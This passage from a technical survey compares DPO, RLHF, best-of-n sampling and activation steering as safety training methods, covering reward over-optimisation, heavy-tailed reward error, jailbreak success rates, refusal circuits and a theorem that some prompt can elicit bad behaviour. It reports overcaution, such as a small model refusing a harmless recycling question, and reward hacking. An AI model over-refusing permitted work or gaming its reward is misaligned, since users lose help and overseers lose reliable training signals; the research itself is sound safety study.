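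The formula for RLHF fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is not strong evidence that the methods follow the same law. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation, so the models were not just exploiting a preference for longer summaries.

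The same pattern appeared in the probability of preferred responses, where a moderate fall went with better summaries and a large fall with worse ones. The reference policy has usually been trained on responses like the preferred ones, so a policy that moves away from it tends to make them less likely. Likelihood displacement is therefore partly a normal side effect of DPO, and is harmful only when the probability falls too far or shifts to bad responses.

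The equivalence proof explains part of this shared failure, since lowering β moves the common optimum towards any bad responses that people's comparisons favour. But it doesn't explain why DPO gets worse partway through its first pass over the data. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to DPO being able to raise the probability of responses missing from the dataset, whereas an RLHF policy goes wrong by sampling responses that the reward model has never learned to score. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, so the similar curves don't mean that RLHF and DPO start to fail at the same distance.

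In later safety experiments, over-optimisation often shows up as too many refusals. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) had to keep PPO's KL divergence below 6 because wrongful refusals rose steeply beyond that. In an example from *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a small GRPO-trained model refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint, on the grounds that it could not support human rights violations.

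Such problems may not show up in the training metrics. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between DPO's loss and the quality of the summaries. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusals with DPO. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. Sixteen requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely, but they were enough to show that the training had failed.

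### Direct comparisons on safety

Janiak and colleagues ran the most closely matched test of the two methods. They started every method from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model and used the same mixture of general and safety comparisons. They also tested ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference policy. A larger model judged the responses and agreed with human raters on 98.4% of safety judgements. The table shows how often each model answered a harmful request it should have refused.

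| Method | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| RLHF with PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are sets of harmful requests from outside the training data. DPO and PPO both generalised far better than the other two methods, but their failure rates differed. PPO answered more than three times as many harmful requests as DPO when the requests resembled the training data. When sampling was less random, PPO did better on DataAdvisor, failing on 0.4% of requests against DPO's 2.6%. Measuring only one of these models would have given a developer a rough idea of the other's safety, but not its failure rate.

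Haldar and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters resisted attacks. When an optimiser added text to harmful requests to get round refusals, attacks on the larger model succeeded 37.2% of the time after DPO and 62.2% after GRPO. On SALAD, another attack benchmark, the order reversed, with 78.9% for DPO and 66.5% for GRPO. The comparison is less fair than the one by Janiak and colleagues because GRPO used a reward model trained on different preference data. GRPO's poor results could come from a weak reward model rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

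The loss function also mattered a great deal. Haldar and colleagues built several losses that could learn either from fixed comparisons or from fresh samples drawn from the policy. With one loss, the two versions were almost equally robust. The two kinds of attack succeeded 0% and 16.2% of the time with fixed comparisons, and 1.5% and 17.0% with fresh samples. With another loss, the rates were 11.6% and 39.0% with fixed comparisons, and 56.3% and 87.6% with fresh samples. Such gaps therefore shouldn't be attributed simply to the choice between DPO-style training and reinforcement learning.

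Reinforcement learning can fail where DPO doesn't, because it can only reward responses that the policy samples. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares methods for teaching models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicts what they have memorised. The base models rarely did this, so GRPO had few good examples to reinforce and produced only small gains. DPO, whose dataset supplied the examples, produced the largest gains. Safety training could have the same problem if the policy almost never refuses, but the study didn't test refusals.

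### What happens inside the model

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied how the training objective changes the internal mechanism of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each model in three ways: with plain supervised fine-tuning, with supervised examples that included reasoning about safety, and with ORPO. They did not compare DPO with RLHF or test any online methods.

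The training data were only partly matched. Both supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. The differences below could therefore come from the data as well as the training objective. Each table cell gives the success rate of jailbreaks from a large test set, then the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

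| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals (its *refusal circuit*) using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They copied the activations of one component at a time from one run of the model to another and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to refuse. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain supervised training was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP near the end of the network, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training,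 so the circuit also depends on the base model.

These differences affected how the models responded to changes in their activations. Pushing Gemma's activations towards refusal in the layers where it seemed to detect harm reduced the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 points after plain supervised training. A similar push in Llama quickly damaged its general knowledge under all three training objectives.

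Some of the circuit findings are uncertain. For Gemma, resampling the prompts considerably changed the ranking of components after supervised training or ORPO. Also, when the same Gemma model was run twice, it refused in one run and complied in the other on 7% of the harmless prompts.

Results for ORPO can't be assumed to hold for DPO here either. Both methods learn from fixed pairs, but in the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, the rate of answering DataAdvisor's harmful requests was 45.8% after ORPO training and only 2.4% after DPO training. Finding out whether DPO and RLHF produce different refusal circuits would take the same kind of analysis on models trained with those two methods from the same comparisons.

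## What safety guarantees does RLHF have to pass on?

DPO can inherit only the guarantees that RLHF has. Researchers have proved several, but nearly all concern average reward, while safety teams usually care about rare harm and prompts that an attacker chooses.

### What the KL penalty bounds

The reference policy pays no KL penalty, and the RLHF optimum scores at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective. It follows that

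β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ average reward of π* − average reward of π_ref

where both averages use the reward model's scores. When the scores have a limited range, this gives the limit on KL divergence that Song and colleagues use, which still allows a huge rise in the probability of a single response.

This inequality doesn't include true quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward model's score into a true part and a spurious part, and the optimum favours responses for both. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. The paper also says that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty. Those runs lack even this bound, and they have no DPO counterpart,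 because DPO's implicit reward is zero everywhere when β is zero.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a small KL divergence limits the harm from a flawed reward depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The paper treats measured reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), and light-tailed otherwise.

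Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good (utility 1) and half are bad (utility 0). The error is unrelated to quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A new policy raises the total probability of responses with errors above t to 1/√t and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. This change depends only on error, so half of the new policy's responses are still good.

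| t | Share of responses with errors above t | Average measured reward | KL divergence | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | over 100 | 0.128 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | over 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | over 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

When errors in the reward have a heavy tail, measured reward can grow while the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks, with no gain in utility. Raising an event's probability from q to a adds roughly a · ln(a/q) nats of divergence. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows much more slowly than the error itself, so a policy can exploit extreme errors with little divergence. If the error exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, raising the probability of an error above 10,000 to 1% would require about 100 nats.

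Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy meets any reward target, however high, within any KL limit, however small. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is true of ordinary RLHF. It shows that such policies exist, but training might never find one. Heavy tails also invalidate the proof that links RLHF to DPO, because they make the normalising sum Z infinite for every β, which leaves the formula for the best policy undefined.

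They also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. This holds as stated only if the tails are thinner than an exponential. For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x) and utility exceeds x with probability e^(−2x). As β falls towards 1, measured reward grows without limit, but average utility rises only from 0.5 to 1. At β = 1 and below, no optimum exists.

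Independence is the less realistic condition. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. Someone who keeps just the highest-scoring responses therefore gets almost only mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why true quality fell in the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though the reward models Kwa's group tested look light-tailed.

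Developers can partly check the tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.02 in reward. But 16,000 samples are too few to show much about one-in-a-million errors, and nobody can measure the error itself without knowing the true utility. Capping the reward rules out this failure, but it can do harm where the real stakes are extreme, as with a trading agent that stops distinguishing a large loss from a ruinous one.

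Two papers from 2026 partly address the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more. This prevents unlimited reward inflation for some heavy tails, but the theorem doesn't cover power laws such as the 1/t² above. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* proves bounds for training with an imperfect reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails open.

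### Low reward error, high regret

A reward model can be unsafe to optimise even when the reward is capped. A policy's *regret* is how far its true average reward falls below a comparison policy's, and it can be large even when the reward model is accurate on its training distribution. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this for a problem with four responses in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The standard fit to the comparisons converges on the true reward, by a measure that weights errors according to the data, but a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects.

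*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a KL penalty can fail to help. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49.9% of the time, and an excellent one and a harmful one 0.05% of the time each. The true rewards are 0.5 for the plain answer, 1 for the excellent one and 0 for the other two.

The developer samples 1,000 pairs from this policy for labelling. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in any pair. In that case, the true reward and one that swaps the scores of the excellent and harmful answers fit the data equally well. If the reward model learns the swapped version, its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.001.

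| Policy | Plain answer | Harmful answer | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.05 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.2 | 91.4% | 1.1% | 0.47 | 0.46 |

DPO reaches the same policies if it can represent the same two rewards, so under the equivalence it fails in the same way. The plain answer also loses most of its probability at β = 0.05, even though labellers prefer it to the useless one, which is a case of likelihood displacement. A stronger penalty prevents the failure in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder one in which no value of β works well.

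A standard inequality shows what went wrong:

average reward error under the new policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error under the reference policy)

Here C is the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over the new policy's responses. At β = 0.05, C is about 1,830, so the inequality allows an average error of 1.35, which is no limit for rewards between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is only about 7 nats because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, C rises from about 10,000 to 100 million while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

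More data would usually fix the swapped scores, but not a reward that measures the wrong thing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward reflects the long-term value of a situation, so a step with low true reward gets a high score because it leads to a valuable goal. In the paper's main example, even with unlimited comparisons, the policy that maximises this learned reward has a true average reward of −1, while the best policy's average is positive.

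### Guarantees that need less coverage

Both RLHF and DPO treat the fitted reward as if it were correct. Zhu and colleagues instead judge each policy by the worst reward still plausible given the data, an approach called pessimism. The regret then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best policy, even if they don't cover every policy that training might produce. But the theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a reward that is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not be able to apply the algorithm directly to a neural network.

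Huang and colleagues get a similar guarantee with a small change to DPO, called chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). DPO's loss uses ln z, where z = π(y) / π_ref(y), and χPO replaces this with z + ln z. When z is 1,000, ln z is about 6.9 and z + ln z is about 1,007. The change corresponds to adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence to RLHF. This divergence equals (C − 1) / 2, so it grows with the ratios themselves. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 485 million times as likely as it is under π_ref, while χPO's limit is around 21 times.

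In the example with the swapped scores, χPO's optimum at β = 0.05 gives the plain answer 99.5% of the time and the harmful one 0.5%. With the same faulty reward model, its true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.02 under the KL penalty alone.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, χPO's regret against a comparison policy is at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · ln(N/δ) / n)

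Rewards lie between 0 and R, implicit rewards differ by at most V, N is the number of available policies, and C now describes the comparison policy. DPO's bound depends instead on the worst-covered policy available. A developer can check only some of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|
| Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy | Yes, from records of how the data were collected |
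| Implicit rewards differ by at most V | Yes, by measuring or clipping them |
| Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model | Partly, since circular preferences would disprove it |
| The network can represent the penalised optimum | No, because nobody knows the optimum |
| β suits the comparison policy | No, because the best value depends on the unknown true reward |
| Future prompts resemble the training prompts | Only for past use, and attackers can choose unusual prompts |

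If the developer sets β without knowing the comparison policy, a weaker version of the guarantee still holds, with C² in place of C. The Bradley-Terry condition is harder to relax. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, no matter how much data it has.

The bound also requires a lot of data. If the best and worst responses are 5 apart in reward, so that people prefer the best 99.3% of the time, e^(2R) is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, the bound isn't useful until the developer has more than 485 million comparisons. Even then, a bound on average reward is a weak safety guarantee. If a harmful answer lowers reward by 1 unit, a regret of 0.01 still allows harm in 1% of responses.

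χPO does better in practice than its bound suggests. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the results with a baseline. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. So χPO tolerates poor settings much better than DPO, but a well-tuned DPO run did about as well as χPO.

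Public preference datasets often break the condition about where the responses come from. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition by training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring responses that are reasonably probable under all of them. On UltraFeedback, a Llama model trained this way beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for one trained with χPO.

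Barla and colleagues' proof covers only problems with finite lists of prompts and responses, and they list the general case as an open problem. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is far too large in a language model for the bound to be useful. Other work has extended χPO to data with ratings and to private or corrupted labels. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), another pessimistic version of DPO, proves that extra unlabelled prompts reduce one part of the error, but uncertainty about people's preferences remains.

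### Can some prompt always bring out bad behaviour?

The guarantees so far average over ordinary prompts. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) study what an attacker can do by choosing the prompt. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, where the ill-behaved component starts with a small weight α. Text that is more typical of the ill-behaved component increases its weight, much as evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses.

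If the components differ by at least D nats per sentence, each sentence of such text multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about e^D. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / D

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the ill-behaved component's. The scores run from −1 to 1. If α is one in a billion, D is 5 and ε is 0.01, the length is between 5 and 6 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length, but doesn't remove the vulnerability.

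Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires an ill-behaved component that has a fixed positive weight, stays bad after every prompt, and remains distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. They summarise it more broadly, as a result about any behaviour with non-zero probability. But the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gives a harmful sentence once in a million, whatever it has just read. Harm has a non-zero probability in that model, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem also requires that the attacker can enter a long enough prompt, and it covers only the model's next sentence.

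Nobody can extract such components from a real model to check these conditions, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. They found that the behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat shifted after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The model's D appeared to be about five times larger after RLHF and other chat training than before. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. The theorem applies to any policy that meets its conditions, whether it was trained with RLHF or DPO.

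An existence proof doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, or whether a filter outside the model would block the response. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how long attackers keep trying, how likely they are to succeed in that time, and how much damage each success causes. A developer can accept the theorem of Wolf and colleagues and still argue on these grounds that the risk is low. That argument depends on success rates for a particular system, so a developer who replaces an RLHF model with a DPO model would have to measure them again.

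## Is picking the best of several samples equivalent to RLHF?

Best-of-n and RLHF both use a reward model to favour some of the reference policy's responses over others, RLHF during training and best-of-n each time a user sends a prompt. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, the two methods earn nearly the same average reward at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Even then, they can treat rare responses very differently.

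### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities, assuming a finite number of responses and no ties in reward. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n do, so the probability of returning y is

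π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The three responses from the DPO derivation, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Best-of-4 returns C only if all four draws are C, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The probability that all four are B or C is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so B gets 0.0609 and A gets the remaining 0.9375. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.484 nats from the reference policy. The RLHF optimum has the same divergence when β is about 0.43.

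| | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | RLHF optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0037 |
| Average reward | 0.3 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

The average rewards differ by only 0.0004, but the RLHF optimum gives the worst response, C, 2.3 times as often as best-of-n sampling does. With n = 16 and the KL divergences matched again, it gives C about 40 times as often, although both policies answer A more than 99.99% of the time.

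Best-of-n has the lower rate here, but it uses only the order of the scores. If C were a disaster with a reward of −10, best-of-4 would still return it 0.16% of the time, while the RLHF optimum with the same β would return it less than once in 100 billion tries.

### What the proofs assume

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, explain why a policy within the same KL limit as the RLHF optimum must be close to that optimum if its average reward is nearly as high. If its average reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. In the example, this puts the two policies about 0.001 nats apart.

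They then prove that best-of-n comes close to the optimal reward under two strong assumptions: each token is independent of the others, and the reward is the sum of a separate reward for each token. For responses of m tokens and n = e^(mδ) samples, where δ is the KL limit per token, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the RLHF optimum approaches zero as m grows.

With 500 tokens and a limit of 0.1 nats per token, n would be about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many samples to draw. The total divergence can also keep growing while the divergence per token shrinks. In numerical tests with random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the total stayed below 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. But even with a divergence that small, a rare harm could become many times more common. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues only conjecture that the two methods also match in their rare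 behaviour.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They also work out when the match is exact for a single output. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by n · u^(n−1), and RLHF multiplies it by e^(r/β) and a constant. The two agree everywhere only if r equals β(n − 1) ln u plus a constant. An exact match therefore requires one particular shape of reward distribution and continuous outputs, whereas text is discrete.

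Under other strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximate conversion from n to β. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, n = 16 corresponds to a β of about 0.62 and n = 1,000 to about 0.32, so drawing over sixty times as many samples only roughly halves β.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) replaces average reward with the *win rate*, the chance that a response from the new policy beats one from the reference policy. If rewards are continuous and there are no ties, best-of-n has a win rate of n / (n + 1) and a KL divergence from the reference policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4, best-of-n wins 80% of the time at a divergence of 0.636 nats, while the best possible policy at that divergence wins 80.4% of the time. The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage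 point.

The best possible policy here is an RLHF optimum for a reward that replaces each raw score with its rank u, which lies between 0 and 1. Gui and colleagues therefore show that best-of-n is nearly equivalent to RLHF on ranks, which developers don't usually run.

Even RLHF with ranks as rewards differs from best-of-n in how often it produces the worst responses. Best-of-4 returns a response from the reference policy's lowest-scoring 1% only if all four draws fall in that 1%, which happens once in 100 million tries. The optimal policy for rank-based RLHF with the same KL divergence returns one about once in 2,700 tries.

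Many papers had treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when n draws rarely include the same response twice, so it is inaccurate for prompts with one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France. It errs on the safe side by overstating how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy.

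### A cap that standard RLHF lacks

Best-of-n can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice once in a million responses to a prompt, best-of-4 gives it at most four times in a million. This holds for every prompt and every reward model, even one that scores dangerous advice highest.

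The RLHF optimum has no such cap. Suppose the example also includes a dangerous response D with a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10. At β = 0.43, the optimum multiplies D's weight by e^(10/0.43), which is over 10 billion, so D ends up with more than 99.9% of the probability.

That policy is nearly 14 nats from the reference, so a fairer comparison with best-of-4 would use an RLHF optimum closer to the reference. If the developer raises β until the optimum is only 0.484 nats away, D still gets about 2.9%, which is roughly 7,000 times the maximum possible under best-of-4.

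RLHF on ranks limits how much more likely a response can become. D can rank no higher than first, whether its score is 1.1 or 10, and the rank-based optimum that matches best-of-4 can make a response at most about five times as likely. So a similar protection carries over to the kind of RLHF in Gui and colleagues' proof, but not to RLHF on raw scores.

The cap also limits improvement. Suppose a jailbreak cuts the reference policy's refusal rate to 1%. Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-16 would refuse only 15% of the time, whereas RLHF could in principle raise the rate to nearly 100%.

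The cap is weaker for block-wise best-of-n, which Beirami and colleagues also analyse. In this method, a program draws several candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. With four candidates for each of ten blocks, a complete response can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

### Would training find the rare response?

The RLHF optimum is the result of perfect optimization, but real training learns from the responses it samples. If D keeps its initial probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples for that prompt have a 10% chance of including it, and a million samples have a 63% chance. A training run divides its samples among many prompts, so it would probably never sample a dangerous response specific to one of them.

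*Rejection sampling* simulates the RLHF optimum by drawing from the reference policy and accepting only some of the draws. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), this can take on the order of e^(R/β) draws, where R is the highest possible reward. For R = 10 and β = 0.43, that is over 10 billion. In the example, about a million would be enough, because D's probability can't rise more than a millionfold.

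Reinforcement learning searches less blindly because each update changes the policy that produces the next samples. Training can therefore reach D through responses that resemble it and score slightly better than average. A flaw that affects many responses, such as a reward model's preference for certain formatting, is easy to find this way, but a single strange string with an inflated score is much harder.

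RLHF may therefore never produce D in practice. But this depends on the search failing, which a longer run or a better optimizer makes less likely. The cap on best-of-n applies regardless of how good the search is.

### Over-optimisation with many samples

The cap loosens as n grows. In the earlier example, the reward model swaps the scores of a rare excellent answer and a rare harmful one, each with a reference probability of 0.05%. Best-of-16 gives the harmful answer 0.8% of the time and has a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.02 for the RLHF optimum at β = 0.05. With n = 2,000, best-of-n gives the harmful answer 63% of the time, and its true reward falls to 0.18.

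Huang, Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. For best-of-n, the average probability ratio C from the guarantees for RLHF can't exceed n, so the average error in the reward is at most √(n × mean squared error). With a mean squared error of 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because the error can't be larger than that anyway. They also construct cases in which the loss of true reward grows roughly in proportion to √n. But a small n may miss the good responses, so developers have to find an n that is neither too small nor too large, and the best value can differ from prompt to prompt.

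In their experiments, the damage depended heavily on the reward model. They used reward models to pick from 8,192 answers that Phi-3-Mini, a small model, gave to school mathematics problems. Selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models and raised it by 12% to 13% with the two largest.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports larger drops with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As n rose to 512, accuracy on school mathematics fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5%. On difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

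*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces such reversals to the highest scores among right and wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The wrong answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A right answer usually outscores a wrong one, but a score above 5 is over 13 times as likely to belong to a wrong answer as to a right one. With enough samples, best-of-n therefore nearly always returns a wrong answer.

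### Remedies

Huang, Block and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, a method that sets the amount of optimization independently of the number of draws. It accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest-scoring response. No response can become more than about R/β times as likely, however many draws the developer makes. The method uses the same chi-squared penalty as χPO, but applies it at run time. With the smallest reward model, the 5.6% loss in accuracy became a 0.9% gain, which was within the margin of error. With the two largest, the method did about as well as best-of-n.

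Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, and subtract a penalty that grows with the prediction error. On school mathematics, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%, only 1.5 points below its peak. On the difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy was 22.1% with the penalty alone and 11.0% with the combined score, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on those tasks even with the penalty applied.

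Whether plain best-of-n needs replacing depends partly on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate and assume that the reward model usually ranks two typical responses correctly. They prove that best-of-n is then optimal if the developer chooses n well. A large n can still cause over-optimisation, so they propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Inference-time pessimism can do much worse than this variant when measured by win rate.

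A simpler remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the method's distance from the RLHF optimum. Soft best-of-n keeps the n-fold cap because it still chooses among n draws. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots and found that it helped only modestly. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations under every type of scoring error.

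### When the selection step is missing

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its protection works only when a program samples and scores several responses. Suppose the reference policy answers 5% of a certain kind of harmful request, and best-of-16 with a good reward model reduces this to almost zero. The rate returns to 5% for anyone who downloads the weights and uses them without best-of-n, or for an internal tool that requests only one response to save money. RLHF changes the weights themselves, so every copy keeps its protection unless further fine-tuning removes it.

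Best-of-n takes more compute than ordinary sampling because it generates n responses to each prompt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* and *BOND* both avoid this by training the model to imitate best-of-n with a single response. Best-of-n has a guaranteed limit on how far its output distribution can move from the original model's, but a trained model that only approximates best-of-n no longer has that guarantee.

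Imitation can also reintroduce likelihood displacement. When Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst of eight responses, a loss that only compared the two tended to shift probability to very long responses. Adding a supervised term on the best responses largely fixed this.

An attacker can also use best-of-n to draw many responses and keep the most harmful one, as Beirami and colleagues warn. If the model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, 50 draws have a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

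## Is steering activations equivalent to fine-tuning?

Activation steering, like best-of-n, doesn't change a model's weights. Its simplest form, adding the same vector to the activations at every token position, still has exactly the same effect as changing a bias. Other forms only approximate fine-tuning, and how closely they do so depends on what a researcher means by "steering".

### Adding a vector is the same as changing a bias

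A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. If a developer then adds a steering vector v with strength α, the output is

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with a new bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to treat steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters. It holds for every input and every strength, so the steered model and the model with the edited bias give the same outputs on all prompts, including any that an attacker writes. (Many current models have no bias at this point, but a missing bias is the same as a bias of zero.)

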